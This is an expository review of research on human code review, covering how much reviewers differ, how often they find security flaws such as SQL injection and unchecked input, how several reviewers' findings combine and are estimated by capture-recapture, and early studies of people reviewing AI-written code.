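None of the jEdit, comment, test-first and decomposition experiments included a personality questionnaire, so they can't show whether, for example, conscientious people find more bugs. The closest measure was a psychological test in the comment experiment of how easily recently seen words influenced people's judgement. About 70% of participants were susceptible, but the comments did not stop them from finding other types of bug.

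Most of the variation between reviewers is unexplained. In the jEdit experiment, time was the only characteristic strong enough to enter the regression for all defects, and it accounted for 28% of the variation in total scores. The correlation between scores on different changes suggests that roughly another 28% was luck or specific to one change. That leaves more than 40% for differences between reviewers that persisted throughout the sitting and that no measured characteristic explained. For delocalised defects, the regression with time, memory, review frequency and setting left 46% unexplained. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers chose those four characteristics from a longer list after seeing the data, which came from only 45 people. The articles on the other three experiments don't report how much of the variation between individuals their measurements explained.

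Baum and colleagues concluded that good reviewers largely learn the skill rather than being born with it. The weak association with memory suggests that someone with an average memory can review well. But it rules out only one inborn trait, and other lasting abilities may explain some of the remaining variation.

Participants' own explanations are weak evidence of why one person found more bugs than another. In the experiment with comments, half of the people who saw the special-case comment and found the second such bug said the comment had influenced them extremely, although it had no significant effect on how many people found that bug. In the test-first study, some developers said that reading tests first helped them understand the change better, but it did not help participants find more bugs in the main code. Alebachew and Brown cite an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers looked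 at the profile of the code's author more than they later reported. Such accounts are still useful for suggesting what to measure, such as whether a reviewer ever considers null values.

### From an online test to a reviewer's own code

None of these experiments compared people's scores with how well they review code at work. There is good reason to expect some relationship, because the tools and programming language were realistic and careful reading is useful in any project. But a single test would be an imprecise guide even if the test and the job required exactly the same skill. With a reliability of 0.48, a score on one large jEdit change would correlate at about 0.69 with a person's true detection rate on similar code. If skill with unfamiliar code had a hypothetical correlation of 0.5 with skill on one's own code, the score would explain about 12% of the variance in reviewing skill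 at work.

Familiarity with the code could change how reviewers rank against each other, as well as raise everyone's scores. At Microsoft and in Chromium OS, reviewers who knew the code generally did better. Baum and colleagues explain that people can work around the limits of memory by combining several items into one familiar unit. A developer who knows a project well may remember an entire procedure as "the usual way we save a file" and notice at once when a change departs from it. The same developer might do badly on jEdit if its code is unfamiliar.

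The tests also removed some of the help reviewers normally have. In the jEdit experiment, participants could see the changed methods but not the rest of the program, and could not ask the author what a line was for. One participant complained that a website was a poor substitute for a full programming environment. Reviewers who are good at asking questions or running code would have little chance to show it under these conditions.

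Attention probably differs even more. The three jEdit changes contained 22 defects in about 750 lines, and one participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". The researchers had asked participants to look for correctness defects and raffled cash prizes among those who found them at an above-median rate. Bugs are usually rarer at work, and a person who excels in a half-hour test may not stay vigilant for months.

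Training can make an experiment somewhat more realistic. Before the review, di Biase and colleagues had participants add three features to the game, the last of which involved the parts of the program they would later review. After this hour of practice, which is very different from years of maintaining a system, participants still found only 44% of the planted defects on average.

For a direct comparison, with a team's consent, researchers could plant bugs in several changes to the team's own project and give the same developers several unfamiliar changes of similar difficulty.

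## Experiments on finding vulnerabilities

The bugs in the code-change experiments made a program crash or give a wrong answer, so a reviewer can notice them by imagining ordinary use. A vulnerability may cause no trouble until somebody attacks the program. Several experiments have measured how many developers notice vulnerabilities. Two of them help to show whether the developers who missed a vulnerability were not looking for one or would not have recognised it.

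### Code that works until someone attacks it

Suppose a company's staff system lets employees buy extra days of holiday. To find an employee's record, the program runs this line:

```java
String query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + id + "'";
```

The line inserts the user's input into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. If the user types E1042, the database returns the record of employee E1042, and every ordinary test passes. But an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead. The command then selects every record in which the ID is empty or 1 equals 1, which is every record in the table. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it by sending the input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the input as an instruction.

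Another line works out the price:

```java
double cost = daysToBuy * pricePerDay;
```

At $100 a day, someone who buys three days pays $300. Someone who enters −3 is charged −$300, so the company pays them. The line that multiplies the price by the number of days is correct, but no code there or elsewhere checks that the number is positive. If the programmer had typed a plus sign instead of the multiplication sign, almost every customer would get a wrong price and somebody would soon complain.

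Both flaws are examples of improper input validation, which means using input without checking that it is safe. But SQL injection is well known, and a command pasted together from pieces is a warning sign. To spot the unchecked number of days, a reviewer has to think of an attack that would exploit it.

### Thirty hired reviewers

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities* is a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley. For one of its studies, researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small content management system, a program for running a website. The system had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection; cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in other visitors' browsers; and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious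 page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where the visitor is logged in.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities. The reviewers were not very effective overall, and they differed significantly from one another, though some of the variation in such a short test must be luck. Neither experience nor education correlated with effectiveness. But in a sample this small, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

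All of these reviewers knew their job was to look for vulnerabilities, so failing to think about security can't be the main reason for their low scores.

### A famous attack and an obscure one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested whether 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, would find a security flaw during code review. Each person reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. The researchers randomly gave 80 people a version with an SQL injection vulnerability and 66 a version that didn't check the number of days, and didn't mention security to either group. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, a mishandled special case.

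After the review, participants answered questions about their security knowledge. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 people) | Unchecked number of days (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
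| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

In the first review, the detection rate for the SQL injection was about three times as high as for the unchecked number. (The article's figure of seven times is an odds ratio. Its text also gives 18% for the unchecked number, but its own counts make it 21%.)

Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to the visibility of a textbook attack. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because the SQL injection is a suspicious line that a reviewer can point to, while the other flaw is a missing line. An experiment with one flaw of each kind can't separate these explanations.

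The experiment's 65% detection rate for SQL injection may not hold at work. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a collection of security-related reviews, cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Reviewers in the experiment could see everything they needed to understand the attack in one short change, whereas in a large system, input may pass through several files before it reaches the database.

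The 52% of participants who found the ordinary bug were not significantly more likely than the rest to find the vulnerability. The same skill may still help with both, because one bug and one vulnerability per person make a very weak test. But the result gives companies no reason to assume that their best bug-finders are also their best security reviewers.

### Not looking and not knowing

People who found the vulnerability only after the warning evidently knew enough to recognise it but had not been looking for it. Those who still missed it probably lacked that knowledge. If so, failure to look for the vulnerability explains 13 of the 28 initial misses of the SQL injection (46%), but only 7 of the 52 initial misses of the unchecked number (13%).

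Participants' explanations fit this reading well for SQL injection. Most of those who found it on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security, and those who never found it most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. The explanations for missing the unchecked number are more mixed. People who never found it mentioned inattention ten times, a focus on other aspects of the code nine times and a lack of knowledge only six times. Every programmer knows that multiplying a positive number by a negative one gives a negative result, but many seem to lack the habit of asking whether a user could enter a negative number.

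The split between the two causes is also approximate. No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 late finders might have succeeded just because they read it a second time. In that case, the figures exaggerate the effect of not looking. On the other hand, eight explanations came from people who had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability and so had little reason to keep searching. A few participants also said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't confident enough to report it.

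### Security instructions and checklists

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided the problem of the second reading. They gave different people different instructions before a single review. The 150 participants read a 160-line Java change that registered new users on a website. It had two vulnerabilities:

- **Sensitive data in a log.** If the program failed to save a new account, it wrote the whole database command to a log file, including the user's email address and password data.
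- **An outdated algorithm.** The program scrambled passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can now break quickly.

One group received no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these three groups also had to work through a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions adapted from a list by the security organisation OWASP, including some that did not apply to the change. The other group's had seven questions tailored to the change. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

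| Condition | People | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instructions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instructions and 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instructions and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the average detection rate was 12% without security instructions and 54% with them. The article's figure of eight times is again an odds ratio. This is better evidence that many reviewers miss vulnerabilities they can recognise than the 2021 warning was, because the researchers assigned people at random and each person reviewed the code once.

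Even so, about half of the reviewers looking for security problems missed the log flaw, and almost four in ten missed the use of MD5. Reviewers who were given only the instructions and missed MD5 mostly said they lacked knowledge or experience. For the log flaw, they more often said they had overlooked it. A reviewer can therefore be looking for vulnerabilities, know about a particular type, and still miss one.

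The checklists made no significant difference. Some participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing their review. A checklist also can't supply the knowledge needed to answer its questions. One participant who had a list but missed the MD5 flaw had judged MD5 to be a good choice. Still, the groups were too small to show that such lists are useless. Detection of the MD5 flaw was 7 percentage points higher with the tailored checklist than with instructions alone (95% confidence interval about −13 to +28 points). The inspection experiments also mostly found no clear advantage for checklists.

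### How much the instructed reviewers differed

The published totals imply that, of the 117 people told to look for security issues, 43 found both vulnerabilities, 41 found one and 33 found neither. If finding one vulnerability had been unrelated to finding the other, about 34 would have found both. Of those who found the log vulnerability, 80% also found the MD5 vulnerability, compared with 48% of those who missed the log vulnerability. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

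These counts can be used to estimate how much reviewers differ. If reviewers' true detection rates differ by the same amount on both flaws, the covariance between finding one and finding the other equals the variance of those rates. The covariance here is 0.079, so the standard deviation of the rates is √0.079, or about 28 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 19 to 34 points, but the estimate is well above the 16 to 18 points for ordinary defects in the jEdit experiment.

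Skill may not account for all of this. Both flaws were in one short review, so a participant who hurried or was interrupted could have missed both. People who spent longer were significantly more likely to find the log flaw. Both flaws also concerned the protection of personal data, so someone who handles such data at work had an advantage that might not extend to other vulnerabilities. Braz and colleagues checked statistically for variation between reviewers and reported "little to none". That is hard to reconcile with the counts, unless the other characteristics in their model, such as time spent and security habits, explain why the same people tended to find both flaws.

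A wide spread among reviewers would still make sense, because some programmers know a great deal about security and others almost nothing. While designing the experiment, the researchers asked two security engineers to review the code before reading the checklist. Both engineers found both flaws, compared with only 43 of the 117 instructed participants, though two people are too few to prove much.

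### Specialists who were not told to look

*Defying the Odds* (Andreina, Giesen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers who specialise in risky software think about security without a reminder. The researchers asked 35 developers with experience of Solana, a blockchain platform, for an ordinary review of a small marketplace program, and didn't mention security. The program was a smart contract. Smart contracts transfer digital money automatically, so a vulnerability can be very expensive. Each of the program's three files contained a different type of vulnerability.

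Seven of the 35 participants (20%) found at least one vulnerability, and nobody found them all. Twenty-nine would have released at least one of the vulnerable files. In one file, the program did not check that the owner of an account had approved a transaction. Twenty-five participants said they were fairly or completely confident about explaining and dealing with this type of flaw, but only four found it.

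Overconfidence may explain some of that gap. But six of the seven developers interviewed later could confidently explain the flaw, which suggests that many participants knew about it but did not look for it. The interviewees had volunteered, however, and may have known more than the other participants. Because no participants were given a warning or security instructions, the experiment can't show how many of the misses came from inattention.

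One participant found a vulnerability in each of the three files. If the successes had fallen at random among the 35 people, the chance of this would have been only about 3%, so it may reflect a real difference in skill or effort. The number of vulnerabilities found had almost no correlation with years of experience in reviewing Solana programs (−0.05). That is weak evidence against a benefit of experience, because 28 people found none.

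In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (2021), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues had freelancers review insecure code that stored passwords. Almost half wanted to release it, although they said they felt responsible for security. Reminding half of the participants about security significantly increased their awareness of it.

### Training, instructions and choosing reviewers

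Developers' own accounts suggest that both inattention and ignorance are common. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people who review code. Only nine mentioned security when asked an open question about what they focus on. After vulnerabilities came up in the survey, 111 said they always consider security when reviewing. The true number is probably in between, since people may leave out something they do routinely or claim to do something they feel they should. In separate interviews, seven of ten developers assumed that another team or part of the system handled security.

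The most common difficulty in the survey was a lack of security knowledge and training, which 44 people mentioned. Although 69% said their company or project expected developers to ensure security during review, only 38% said it provided security training, and 12% said security experts reviewed their changes.

If reviewers know about a type of vulnerability but aren't looking for it, a company can help them simply by asking for a security review. Further training would add little for these people. However, the experiments measured the effect of an instruction on a single review, minutes after people had read it. Reviewers may soon stop noticing a notice that appears above every change, especially if most changes contain no vulnerability.

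Reminding reviewers to look for vulnerabilities won't help much if they don't know what to look for. In the 2021 experiment, 45 of the 52 people who had missed the unchecked number of days still missed it after learning that the code contained a vulnerability. Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the how and the why*, saw something similar in a course where 14 student teams earned points for attacking one another's programs. The teams were looking for vulnerabilities but missed some that came from misunderstanding the security requirements, because exploiting them required deeper knowledge.

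To address missing knowledge, Braz and colleagues suggest training built around concrete attacks, which seem easier to remember than general rules, but none of these experiments trained people and then tested them. In the 2021 experiment, participants who had taken security courses found the SQL injection more often, but the relationship was not significant once the analysis accounted for other characteristics. People who take such courses may also have been more interested in security to begin with. Reviewing code frequently and thinking about vulnerabilities when writing code both remained significant predictors of finding a vulnerability in the first review.

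When few reviewers know much about security, a company can also send risky changes to those who do. *Improving The Effectiveness Of Peer Code Review In Identifying Security Defects* (Paul, 2023) describes a prototype that assigns security experts to such changes automatically. The wide spread in results among instructed reviewers suggests that this could help a great deal if the company can identify the experts. Years of experience did not reliably identify them at Berkeley or among the Solana developers, so a test on real code is probably a better guide.

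Good programming tools can reduce the need for anyone to notice a flaw. Andreina and colleagues scanned all 6,324 programs then running on Solana for the type of vulnerability that only two of their 35 reviewers had found, and identified it in just 14. They credit much of this low number to a popular programming framework that performs important security checks automatically.

### Better judgement or more reports

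In the Berkeley experiment, reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported significantly more false ones. A reviewer may therefore find many real vulnerabilities through good judgement or by being willing to report anything that looks suspicious.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Suppose that every place in the code gives a reviewer an impression of danger. Safe places average 0 on some scale and vulnerable places average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A cautious reviewer reports only places that score above 2, and a suspicious one reports everything above 1. They are equally good at telling vulnerable code from safe code. For a third reviewer, who is more discerning, vulnerable places average 2, and this reviewer also reports only those above 2. In a program with 7 vulnerable places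 and 60 safe ones, their average results would be as follows:

| Reviewer | Real vulnerabilities reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Suspicious | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Discerning | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The suspicious and discerning reviewers both have a detection rate of 50%, but the suspicious one makes nearly seven times as many false reports. If reviewers differed only in how readily they report things, those with more real findings would also have more false ones, as happened at Berkeley. If they differed only in judgement and used the same threshold for reporting, their numbers of real and false findings would be unrelated.

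The Berkeley result therefore suggests that some of the spread in security scores comes from something other than judgement. Reviewers may differ in how willing they are to report a suspected vulnerability. They may also differ in effort, because a person who reads twice as much of the program will come across more real vulnerabilities and more false alarms. Partial knowledge could have the same effect, since someone who has learned that displaying user input is dangerous may flag every place where it happens, including those where the program has already made the input safe. But a correlation among 30 people can be statistically significant when it is as low as 0.36, and a correlation that weak would be compatible with large differences in judgement as well.

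The same doubt applies to the 2022 study, in which security instructions improved detection. Braz and colleagues scored each remark by whether it identified a planted vulnerability, so the detection rates don't show how many false reports the instructions produced. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since a reviewer who objects to MD5 probably knows something about it. But some participants may have found the log flaw because they reported every line that handled personal data.

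Even reviewers who have not been told to look for vulnerabilities report false ones. In one of the three Solana files, four people found a real vulnerability and five reported a false one. In another, four people found a real vulnerability and four reported a false one. In the third, two people found the real vulnerability and nobody reported a false one.

False reports are a bigger problem at work than in an experiment, because most changes contain no vulnerability. Even with nothing real to find, the suspicious reviewer in the example would still raise nine or ten false alarms for every 60 safe places. Automatic security scanners also raise many false alarms. *SeRe* cites a study by Charoenwet and colleagues in which combining several scanners caught more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant.

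Employers who test security reviewers should count false reports as well as the vulnerabilities found. Harihareswara, a software consultant, recalls a hiring exercise in which candidates had to find as many vulnerabilities as they could, and the job went to the person who found thirteen. That person may well have been an excellent choice, but a candidate can also do well on such a test by reporting everything. Including some code with no known vulnerabilities, and deducting points for false reports, would make it easier to distinguish reviewers who can recognize vulnerabilities from those who report too much.

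## What several reviewers find together

A company that can't tell its strong reviewers from its weak ones can ask several people to review the same change and hope that each catches defects the others miss. This works less well the more often the reviewers miss the same defects.

### When reviewers miss different defects

Suppose that reviewer 1 has a detection rate of p₁ and reviewer 2 a rate of p₂. Reviewer 1 misses a share 1 − p₁ of the defects. If reviewer 2 is just as likely to find a defect that reviewer 1 missed as any other, the two together miss (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂). Every further reviewer multiplies the remaining share by another factor of this kind, so a group finds

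combined detection rate = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the reviewers. If each has a detection rate of 40%, two reviewers find 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the defects and four find 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%.

Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, use this formula to show that extra people help weak teams most. If each person finds 10% of the defects, going from two people to four raises the total from 19% to 34%. If each finds 90%, it rises only from 99% to 99.99%. But it would take 22 people who each find 10% to match one person who finds 90%.

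The formula also assumes that people work as hard in a group as they would alone. Boodoo and colleagues cite psychological research on free riding, in which group members leave work to others because their own contribution seems unnecessary. If two reviewers with rates of 40% each dropped to 23% because they knew a colleague was also looking, together they would find about as much as one of them working alone. This may be one reason why vulnerabilities in Chromium OS were no more likely to be caught in changes with more reviewers.

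### Defects that everyone misses

Even diligent reviewers who never speak to each other will often miss the same defects, because some defects are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose that half the defects are easy, with a 70% chance that any given reviewer finds them, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average reviewer still finds 40%, but additional reviewers now add much less:

| Reviewers | All defects equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
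|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 4 | 87% | 67% |
| 9 | 99% | 81% |

Two reviews find 91% of the easy defects but only 19% of the hard ones, so nearly all the defects left for a third reviewer are hard ones.

For two reviewers, the size of this effect has an exact formula:

share missed by both = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + covariance

The covariance measures whether defects that are easier for one reviewer are also easier for the other. In the example, both reviewers' chances of finding a defect are 0.3 above their average on easy defects and 0.3 below it on hard ones, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The pair therefore misses 36% + 9% = 45% of the defects.

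Some vulnerabilities are much harder to find than others. In the 2021 security experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection and 21% found the unchecked number of days. Two reviewers drawn at random from a similar group would have an 88% chance of catching the SQL injection between them, but only a 38% chance of catching the unchecked number of days. For at least a 90% chance, a company would need three reviewers for the SQL injection and ten for the number of days.

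### Parallel inspections

To test how much many reviewers find together, researchers have had several teams inspect the same document. *N-Fold inspection*, a 1990 article, proposed this for requirements documents. N teams work independently, and a single moderator merges their lists of defects and removes duplicates. After a pilot study, the article called the method cost-effective and suggested it for mission-critical systems.

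In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992), nine teams of three graduate students reviewed a requirements document that contained a known number of planted defects. According to Boodoo and colleagues, the average team found 35% of the defects and all nine teams together found 78%.

Together, the teams missed 22% of the defects. If they had missed defects independently, they would have missed only 2%. Differences in ability between the teams can't explain this gap, because independent teams with the same average detection rate would find even more defects together if some teams were better than others. The likely cause is that the defects varied in difficulty. Schneider and colleagues found that some classes of defect were harder to locate than others.

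The published totals are not enough to determine how the defects varied in difficulty. They are consistent with a document in which no team could find about a fifth of the defects and each team had a 45% chance of finding each of the others, but also with a gradual range from very easy to nearly impossible. In either case, two teams would have found roughly 50 to 54% of the defects, compared with 58% if they had missed defects independently. The teams' tendency to miss the same defects therefore reduced what the first two found together only slightly, but it severely limited what later teams could add. Nine inspections cost about nine times as much as one and found a little over twice as many defects.

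Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections by engineers from industry. Individuals found about 53% of the defects on average, and teams of two found about 76%, close to the 78% expected if the two reviewers missed defects independently. This may be because the defects were fairly similar in difficulty, or because working together helped the pairs enough to offset their shared blind spots. The result suggests that a second reviewer is useful, but it doesn't show that a fifth or a ninth would help as much.

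Boodoo and colleagues avoided the expense of recruiting many teams by combining the results of individuals. Sixteen professionals, who had worked mainly as programmers, separately inspected an 18-page design for a shop's checkout system that contained 19 planted defects. The researchers formed every possible "virtual team" of two to 15 people and counted the defects that at least one member had found. Larger teams found more, but each extra person added less than the one before. Virtual teams preserve the real overlap between people's findings, but they leave out free riding and the meetings in which real teams sometimes discard correct findings.

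Their calculations also suggest why experiments on team size disagree. If researchers compared five teams of two with five teams of four, drawn from people like these 16, they would have a 58% chance of detecting the larger teams' advantage. With ten teams of each size, the chance would be 96%. In the Lucent inspections, four people found no more defects than two people did. Those inspections included more teams than that, but each team inspected different code, which makes a difference harder to detect.

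### Whom to put together

Suppose that a company has two strong reviewers, who each find 60% of defects, two weak ones, who each find 20%, and two changes to review. If their misses are independent, the possible pairs find the following shares:

| Pair | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|
| Strong and strong | 84% |
| Strong and weak | 68% |
| Weak and weak | 36% |

Putting one strong reviewer on each change catches 68% of the defects in both. The weak reviewer in each pair adds only 8 percentage points to what the strong one finds alone. Putting both strong reviewers on one change catches 84% of its defects and 36% of those in the other, an average of 60%. The company should therefore spread its strong reviewers out if the changes are equally important. If one change handles payments and the other alters the colour of a button, it makes sense to put both strong reviewers on the payments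 change.

Reviewers with different specialities can do better than the independent formula predicts. Suppose that half of the defects concern databases and half concern parallel processes. One reviewer finds 70% of the database defects and 10% of the others, and a colleague has the opposite strengths. Each finds 40% overall, but together they find 73% of each kind. The covariance is −0.09, so the pair misses 36% − 9% = 27% of the defects. Two reviewers with the same speciality would find 55%.

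In these examples, two average reviewers with opposite specialities outperform a strong reviewer paired with a weak one, 73% to 68%. Different numbers could reverse the order, and none of the parallel inspections compared these two kinds of pair. The closest evidence comes from Bosch, where pairs who read code from different perspectives found more distinct defects than pairs who used the same checklist. The researchers gave people different tasks instead of choosing people with different knowledge. A company can copy this more easily because it doesn't need to know each reviewer's strengths before asking one to check how the program handles bad input and another to check permissions.

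More reviewers also produce more false reports. False reports may overlap less than real findings do, since two people can misunderstand the same code in different ways. A company that adds a third and fourth reviewer may therefore find a few more defects but get nearly twice as many false reports.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many defects they have both missed. The reasoning behind its formula is as follows:

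1. Reviewer A finds 10 defects and reviewer B finds 8, including 4 that A also found.
2. B found 4 of A's 10 defects. If these are a fair sample of all the defects, B's detection rate is about 40%.
3. B found 8 defects in all. If 8 is 40% of the total, there are about 20 defects.
4. The two found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different defects, so about six remain.

Multiplying 10 by 8 and dividing by 4 gives the same answer, 20. Chance makes this estimate imprecise even if every assumption holds. With 20 defects and totals of 10 and 8, the number in common would be between three and five about 83% of the time, giving estimates from 16 to 27.

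When some defects are harder to find than others, the reviewers' findings overlap more, which makes the estimate too low. If ten of 20 defects are easy and ten are hard, with the same chances as before, each reviewer finds eight on average, and five of those are found by both. The estimate is 8 × 8 ÷ 5, or about 13. Together the two have found 11 different defects, so they would conclude that about two remain, when there are nine.

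Differences in ability do not distort this formula much, but they do distort versions that assume reviewers are equally good. Suppose a strong reviewer finds 24 of 30 defects, a weak one finds 5, and 4 of those defects are found by both. The simple formula gives the correct total, 24 × 5 ÷ 4 = 30. A version that assumes equal reviewers replaces both counts with their average, 14.5, and gives 14.5 × 14.5 ÷ 4, or about 53.

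In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated 48 kinds of two-person inspection, with 30 defects in each document, and found both biases. When ten of the defects were much harder to find than the others and the reviewers were equally good, the simple formula's estimate was typically a third too low. When the defects were equally hard to find but one reviewer was nine times as likely as the other to find each one, the simple formula's estimate was typically 13% too low, while the estimate from the version for equal reviewers was typically 143% too high.

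The formula also overestimates the total when reviewers have opposite specialities, because they find too few of the same defects. The database and parallel-process reviewers would each find eight of 20 defects but have only one or two in common, giving an estimate of 64 or 32. If they had none in common, the formula would divide by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a variant by Chapman that avoids this by adding one to each number and subtracting one from the result. For reviewers who find 10 and 8 defects with 4 in common, it gives (11 × 9 ÷ 5) − 1, or about 19.

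An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company inspects code again whenever reviewers seem to have found less than 57% of the defects. If they have found 20 of 30, and the formula puts the total at 24, the company will think they found 83% instead of 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so it will rightly move on. In the simulations, Chapman's variant led to better decisions overall than never inspecting again, which El-Emam and Laitenberger describe as the usual practice. Low estimates of the total are still risky near the threshold. The reviewers in the earlier example, who found 11 of 20 defects and estimated a total of 13, would think they had found about 86% instead of 55%, and the company would wrongly skip a second inspection.

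Tests on real inspections have been less encouraging. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used results from the NASA professionals, whose requirements documents had between 15 and 29 known defects. They combined the individual results into groups of two to six reviewers and compared six estimators. Most estimates were too low, and no estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers. Some estimators occasionally gave results that were far too high, in one case 15 times the true number for a group of three.

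Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which uses the number of defects that exactly one reviewer found, exactly two found, and so on. It allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three reviewers its typical estimate was 27% too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and tried to correct them by grouping defects by how many reviewers had found them. Their participants were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes, so the correction may not carry over to code.

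*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator, but that there was too little experience of using capture-recapture estimates in practice. Change review is a poor place to get that experience, since most changes have only one or two reviewers and few defects.

Developers can also estimate the total by planting defects before testing and assuming that testers find the same share of real defects as of planted ones. Briand and colleagues credit Mills with proposing this method in 1972. If testers find eight of ten planted defects and 20 real ones, the estimated total is 25 real defects. But planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones, so this estimate is likely to be too low as well.

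### Another reviewer, a better one or another method

A second reviewer is most valuable when people miss defects through haste, fatigue or gaps in knowledge that a colleague doesn't share. A company can check for this by having two people review the same sample of changes separately. If the second person often finds real defects that the first missed, a second reviewer is worth having. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that few other defects remain or that both people miss the same kinds.

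The number of reviewers to add depends on how much effort it takes to find and fix a defect later. Boodoo and colleagues calculated which size of virtual team would save the largest share of that later effort. The cost ratio below compares the effort of finding and fixing a defect after the inspection with the average effort an individual inspector needed to find one.

| Cost ratio | Best team size without a meeting | Best team size with a two-hour meeting |
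|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 13 | 9 |

The calculation covered only teams of two or more, so a single inspector might have been best when the ratio was 1. The exact team sizes come from one design document and 16 people who had never taken part in an inspection, and the calculation leaves out the time authors spend on false reports. It still shows why one fixed team size can't suit every project, since a defect in a heart monitor may justify reading the code many more times than a defect in an office lunch menu.

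Choosing a better reviewer works better than adding a second one when ability varies widely and the company can recognise it. One person who finds 64% of defects does as well as two who each find 40% independently, and takes half as many reviews. If the two tend to miss the same defects, as in the earlier example, one person who finds 55% matches them. But a company that chooses its best reviewer with one short test may get someone who finds fewer defects than it expected.

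When nearly all reviewers miss the same type of defect, the company needs a different method. It might take ten reviewers to catch the missing check on the number of days, but an automated test with an order for −3 days would catch it immediately. An AI review agent could also help if it detects what people tend to overlook.

Changing the instructions can reduce the number of reviewers needed to find a defect. In the 2022 experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, only one of 33 people found the log flaw without security instructions. At that rate, a company would need about 75 reviewers for a 90% chance of catching it, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one person. With security instructions alone, 19 of 41 found it, and at that rate four reviewers would be enough.

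## People reviewing AI-generated code

In the experiments so far, people reviewed code written by other people. No study found so far has measured how many known defects each professional reviewer finds in AI-written code. In the closest studies, researchers watched professionals program with an AI assistant, or told reviewers that human-written code came from an AI.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that planted bugs in AI-written code, but its participants were beginners, 917 students on an introductory programming course in New Zealand. Each student described a task in words, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the program. If the program worked, the system replaced it with a version containing a small bug, such as a loop that ran one step too far. When the first program a student received for a task had a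 planted bug and the student chose to edit it, 92% got it working without another request to the AI. But the students could see a failed test, so they knew there was a bug and what it did, whereas a reviewer usually gets code that has passed its tests and has to notice the problem unaided.

### Fourteen coding sessions

For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Participants could add a feature for updating user profiles on a website, set up a new project, or fix a function that mixed up users' files when several people uploaded at once. One person did all three. The instructions didn't mention security. Although the interviews had just covered it, at least 12 of the 14 left it out of their first request to the AI.

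Only two participants caught a security problem that the instructions had not pointed out. One, a software engineer with about two years' experience, was adding the profile feature. The AI's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change another user's profile by entering that user's ID. The engineer noticed this at once.

An engineer with three years' experience was repairing the upload function. After the AI fixed the original fault, the engineer asked whether any security concerns remained. The AI raised denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with requests, and the engineer admitted not having thought of them. Because the AI found this problem, that leaves only one of the 14 participants who found a problem by reading the code.

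Two successes in 14 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 43%. The participants also didn't all check the same code. Only six worked on the profile feature, and the AI may have written it differently for each one. The stakes were also low. One participant was satisfied with the AI's code in the study but would not have been satisfied with it at work.

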